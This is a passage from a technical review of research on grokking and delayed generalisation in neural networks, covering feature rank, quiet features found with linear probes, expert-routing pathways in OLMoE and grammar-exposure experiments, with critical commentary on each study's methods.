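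With 7,000 images, the 8- and 12-layer networks generalised in two stages. Test accuracy first rose with training accuracy, then rose again after the networks had fitted the training set. The ranks fell from the start of training, increased during the first rise in test accuracy and fell again during the second. The 4-layer network showed no clear delay.

Fan and colleagues also compared networks of the same depth trained on different numbers of images. The networks' weight norms followed almost the same path, although their test accuracy and feature ranks differed. This is good evidence that rank is more informative than the norm in this setting. But rank is hard to interpret alone, because it rose with one improvement in test accuracy and fell with the other.

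The effect of weight decay doesn't fit a simple explanation based on weight norm either. With 5,000 images, a network with a weight decay of 0.005 generalised without a delay, while one with a decay of 0.01 grokked. If the delay were just the time needed to shrink the weights, weaker decay should have lengthened it. With 2,000 images, the network with weaker decay didn't generalise at all.

Fan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more prone to grokking, but their comparison also changes the scale of the networks' outputs. Multiplying every weight matrix by eight makes the outputs of a ReLU network about 4,100 times as large with 4 layers and about 69 billion times as large with 12, ignoring bias terms. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger output scale lengthened the delay before generalisation, so it could explain much of the effect of depth. Manir and Rupa found no steady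 trend with depth on modular addition. In one comparison, plain 4-layer networks failed to generalise, while 8-layer networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, grokked.

### Features that form before the loss falls

Features can also form during a plateau in which the network has not fitted its training data. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. They used each example at most once, and training and test performance were both poor at first. On addition, the loss stayed roughly constant over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped almost to zero.

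To see what changed before the loss fell, Naidu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results of standard algorithms. In binary addition, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1 to the next position, so a network needs the carry to output the next digit. They trained linear probes to read the carry from the activations. For the early digits, the probes succeeded before the loss began to fall. The researchers call these quiet features, and suggest that a few correct carries barely reduce the loss until the network has learned the rest of the procedure.

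They then tested whether the network used these features. A probe with weights w and offset b gives both answers equal probability when w · x + b = 0. They replaced each activation vector x with the nearest vector that meets this condition:

x* = x − (w · x + b)w/|w|².

For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the vector (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). This removes the information the probe uses and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The control experiment removed a random direction instead.

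| Task | Feature | Original loss | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

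Removing the carry did far more damage than removing a random direction. Removing the next digit had no effect in 16-bit addition, perhaps because the network also stored it in another direction. These networks had already learned their tasks, so the test shows that the finished network relies on the features, but not that their early appearance caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, so the final network may represent them differently.

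Naidu and colleagues don't regard this as a move from memorisation to generalisation. Their result supports the broader idea that useful features can form while performance is flat, but it doesn't show how a network replaces a memorised solution.

### Pathways through a language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. OLMoE is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

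In this study, a training text counts as memorised once its loss falls below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. The researchers chose the thresholds so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the end of training. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions in maths, code, commonsense and college chemistry. Accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and this took more memorised texts for maths and code than for commonsense and chemistry.

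They then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them, grouped the questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the maths groups they show, texts memorised later had a longer delay before the model answered the matching questions. But the shape of each group's curve follows from the grouping, because questions that the model learned at the same checkpoint must show a jump there, even if accuracy over all questions rises gradually. The gap between matched groups is more informative, but it depends on how the groups were matched.

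To follow what changed inside the model, Li, Fan and Zhou used two measures of a text's pathway, the experts it uses in each layer:

- Pathway distance compares two texts. For each layer, they list the most heavily used experts until these account for 70% of the routing weight. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text's list into the other's.
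- Pathway consistency compares neighbouring layers for one text. The router has a vector for each expert, and a weighted average of these vectors summarises the choice in each layer. Consistency is high when the averages in neighbouring layers point in similar directions. (The printed formula subtracts this similarity from 1, which reverses the sign, but the reported results treat higher values as more consistent.)

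After the model had memorised a group of texts, the distances between their pathways fell and consistency rose. The distances fell fastest in the early layers and increased in the last one. Distances between maths and code texts did not fall steadily, so the change isn't simply a drift of all texts towards the same experts.

The table gives the correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy.

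| Subject | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| College chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they exclude the checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise, leaving fewer than ten. The rank correlation reported for maths, 0.9487, is exactly what four checkpoints with one tie would give. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly, and the number of training steps might predict accuracy about as well. A replication on a model with 55 million weights, without fine-tuning, found correlations of similar strength but also used only ten checkpoints.

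### A bound that assumes fixed routing

Li, Fan and Zhou also give a theoretical reason why shared pathways should help. They consider one layer of experts with a fixed router and define the kernel

Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′) Kⱼ(x, x′),

where gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives expert j and Kⱼ is that expert's own NTK. Two inputs are similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts treat them alike.

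Let H be the matrix of kernel values between n training examples, h its eigenvalues and λ the strength of regularisation. The effective dimension is

d = Σ h/(h + λ).

With λ = 0.1, four eigenvalues of 1 give d = 3.6. Eigenvalues of 3.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same sum but give d = 1.2. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels y, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected squared error is at most

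C₁λ² yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y/n + C₂σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A smaller d lowers the second term, but the first can rise. For labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the first term is proportional to λ²/(h + λ)², which is 100 times as large at h = 0.01 as at h = 1. Simpler routing therefore helps only if the remaining strong directions suit the labels.

The bound also fits the OLMoE results poorly, because it assumes a fixed router and experts in the lazy regime, whereas the observed change is in the routing. It can be used to compare models with different fixed routings, but not to explain why the routing changes during training.

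### When the model sees each text about once

Grokking normally involves many passes through a small training set. In pretraining, a model sees most texts about once, so the loss on each new batch is close to a test loss. That loss can be low because the text follows familiar patterns, and Li, Fan and Zhou accept that a text can count as memorised before the model has trained on it. The delay they report may therefore fall between two kinds of generalisation, first predicting new text of a familiar kind and later answering benchmark questions.

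In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning may have influenced the OLMoE results and that the definition of grokking doesn't use a validation set. They tested grammar instead, using pairs of sentences that differ in one place, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pair counts as exposed if either version of its key phrase appears word for word in the training text.

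Models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs for five of six kinds of grammar, and showed no delay for the sixth. Random splits of the same sizes seldom gave such long delays, which supports a link with exposure. But a pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, so the model may have answered some pairs correctly before it saw the phrase. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier.

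Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order, with generalisation coming before memorisation. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words and 2 million grammatical strings of six words. Guessing every word uniformly gives a loss of 6 log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits per string. A model that has learned the grammar but gives every grammatical string the same probability has a loss of log₂ 2,000,000, or about 20.9 bits. Early in training, the losses on seen and unseen strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, the larger models overfitted in the ordinary way, as their loss on seen strings fell below this level and their loss on unseen strings rose.

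Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which found that models memorise until they hold about 3.6 bits per weight, after which "grokking" begins. But Morris and colleagues found this transition by comparing models trained separately on datasets of different sizes, so it needn't occur late in a single run. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) uses the word in another sense, for models becoming able to copy from earlier text after the training loss has flattened. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that closes the gap between training and test error late and abruptly without memorising, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

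A language model may be grokking even if its average accuracy shows no sharp jump. If a model learns 100 skills abruptly at evenly spaced times, its average accuracy rises in a nearly straight line. A claim of grokking needs evidence that the model fitted particular examples of a skill while still failing on comparable new ones, which is harder to show. The grammar experiment comes closest to showing this, whereas the OLMoE experiment compares loss on one kind of text with accuracy on a different task.

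### Rank during pretraining

Feature rank doesn't follow a single pattern in language models either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of representations in two families of models, Pythia and OLMo. The rank collapsed at the start of training, grew two- to threefold and then shrank, while the training loss fell smoothly. The models matched the statistics of short phrases in the training text most closely near the end of the growth phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the later contraction.

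Muckatira and colleagues found a higher effective rank after generalisation than before it. They measured only the differences between representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the two results can both be right. The whole representation can contract while the part that a particular skill uses expands.

The strongest directions in a model's representation, those with the most variance, may not be the most useful ones. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Pythia model with 1 billion weights scored 84%. Removing the ten strongest directions left it at 85%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%. Effective rank depends most on the strongest directions, so it can change a great deal while the features this task requires stay the same.
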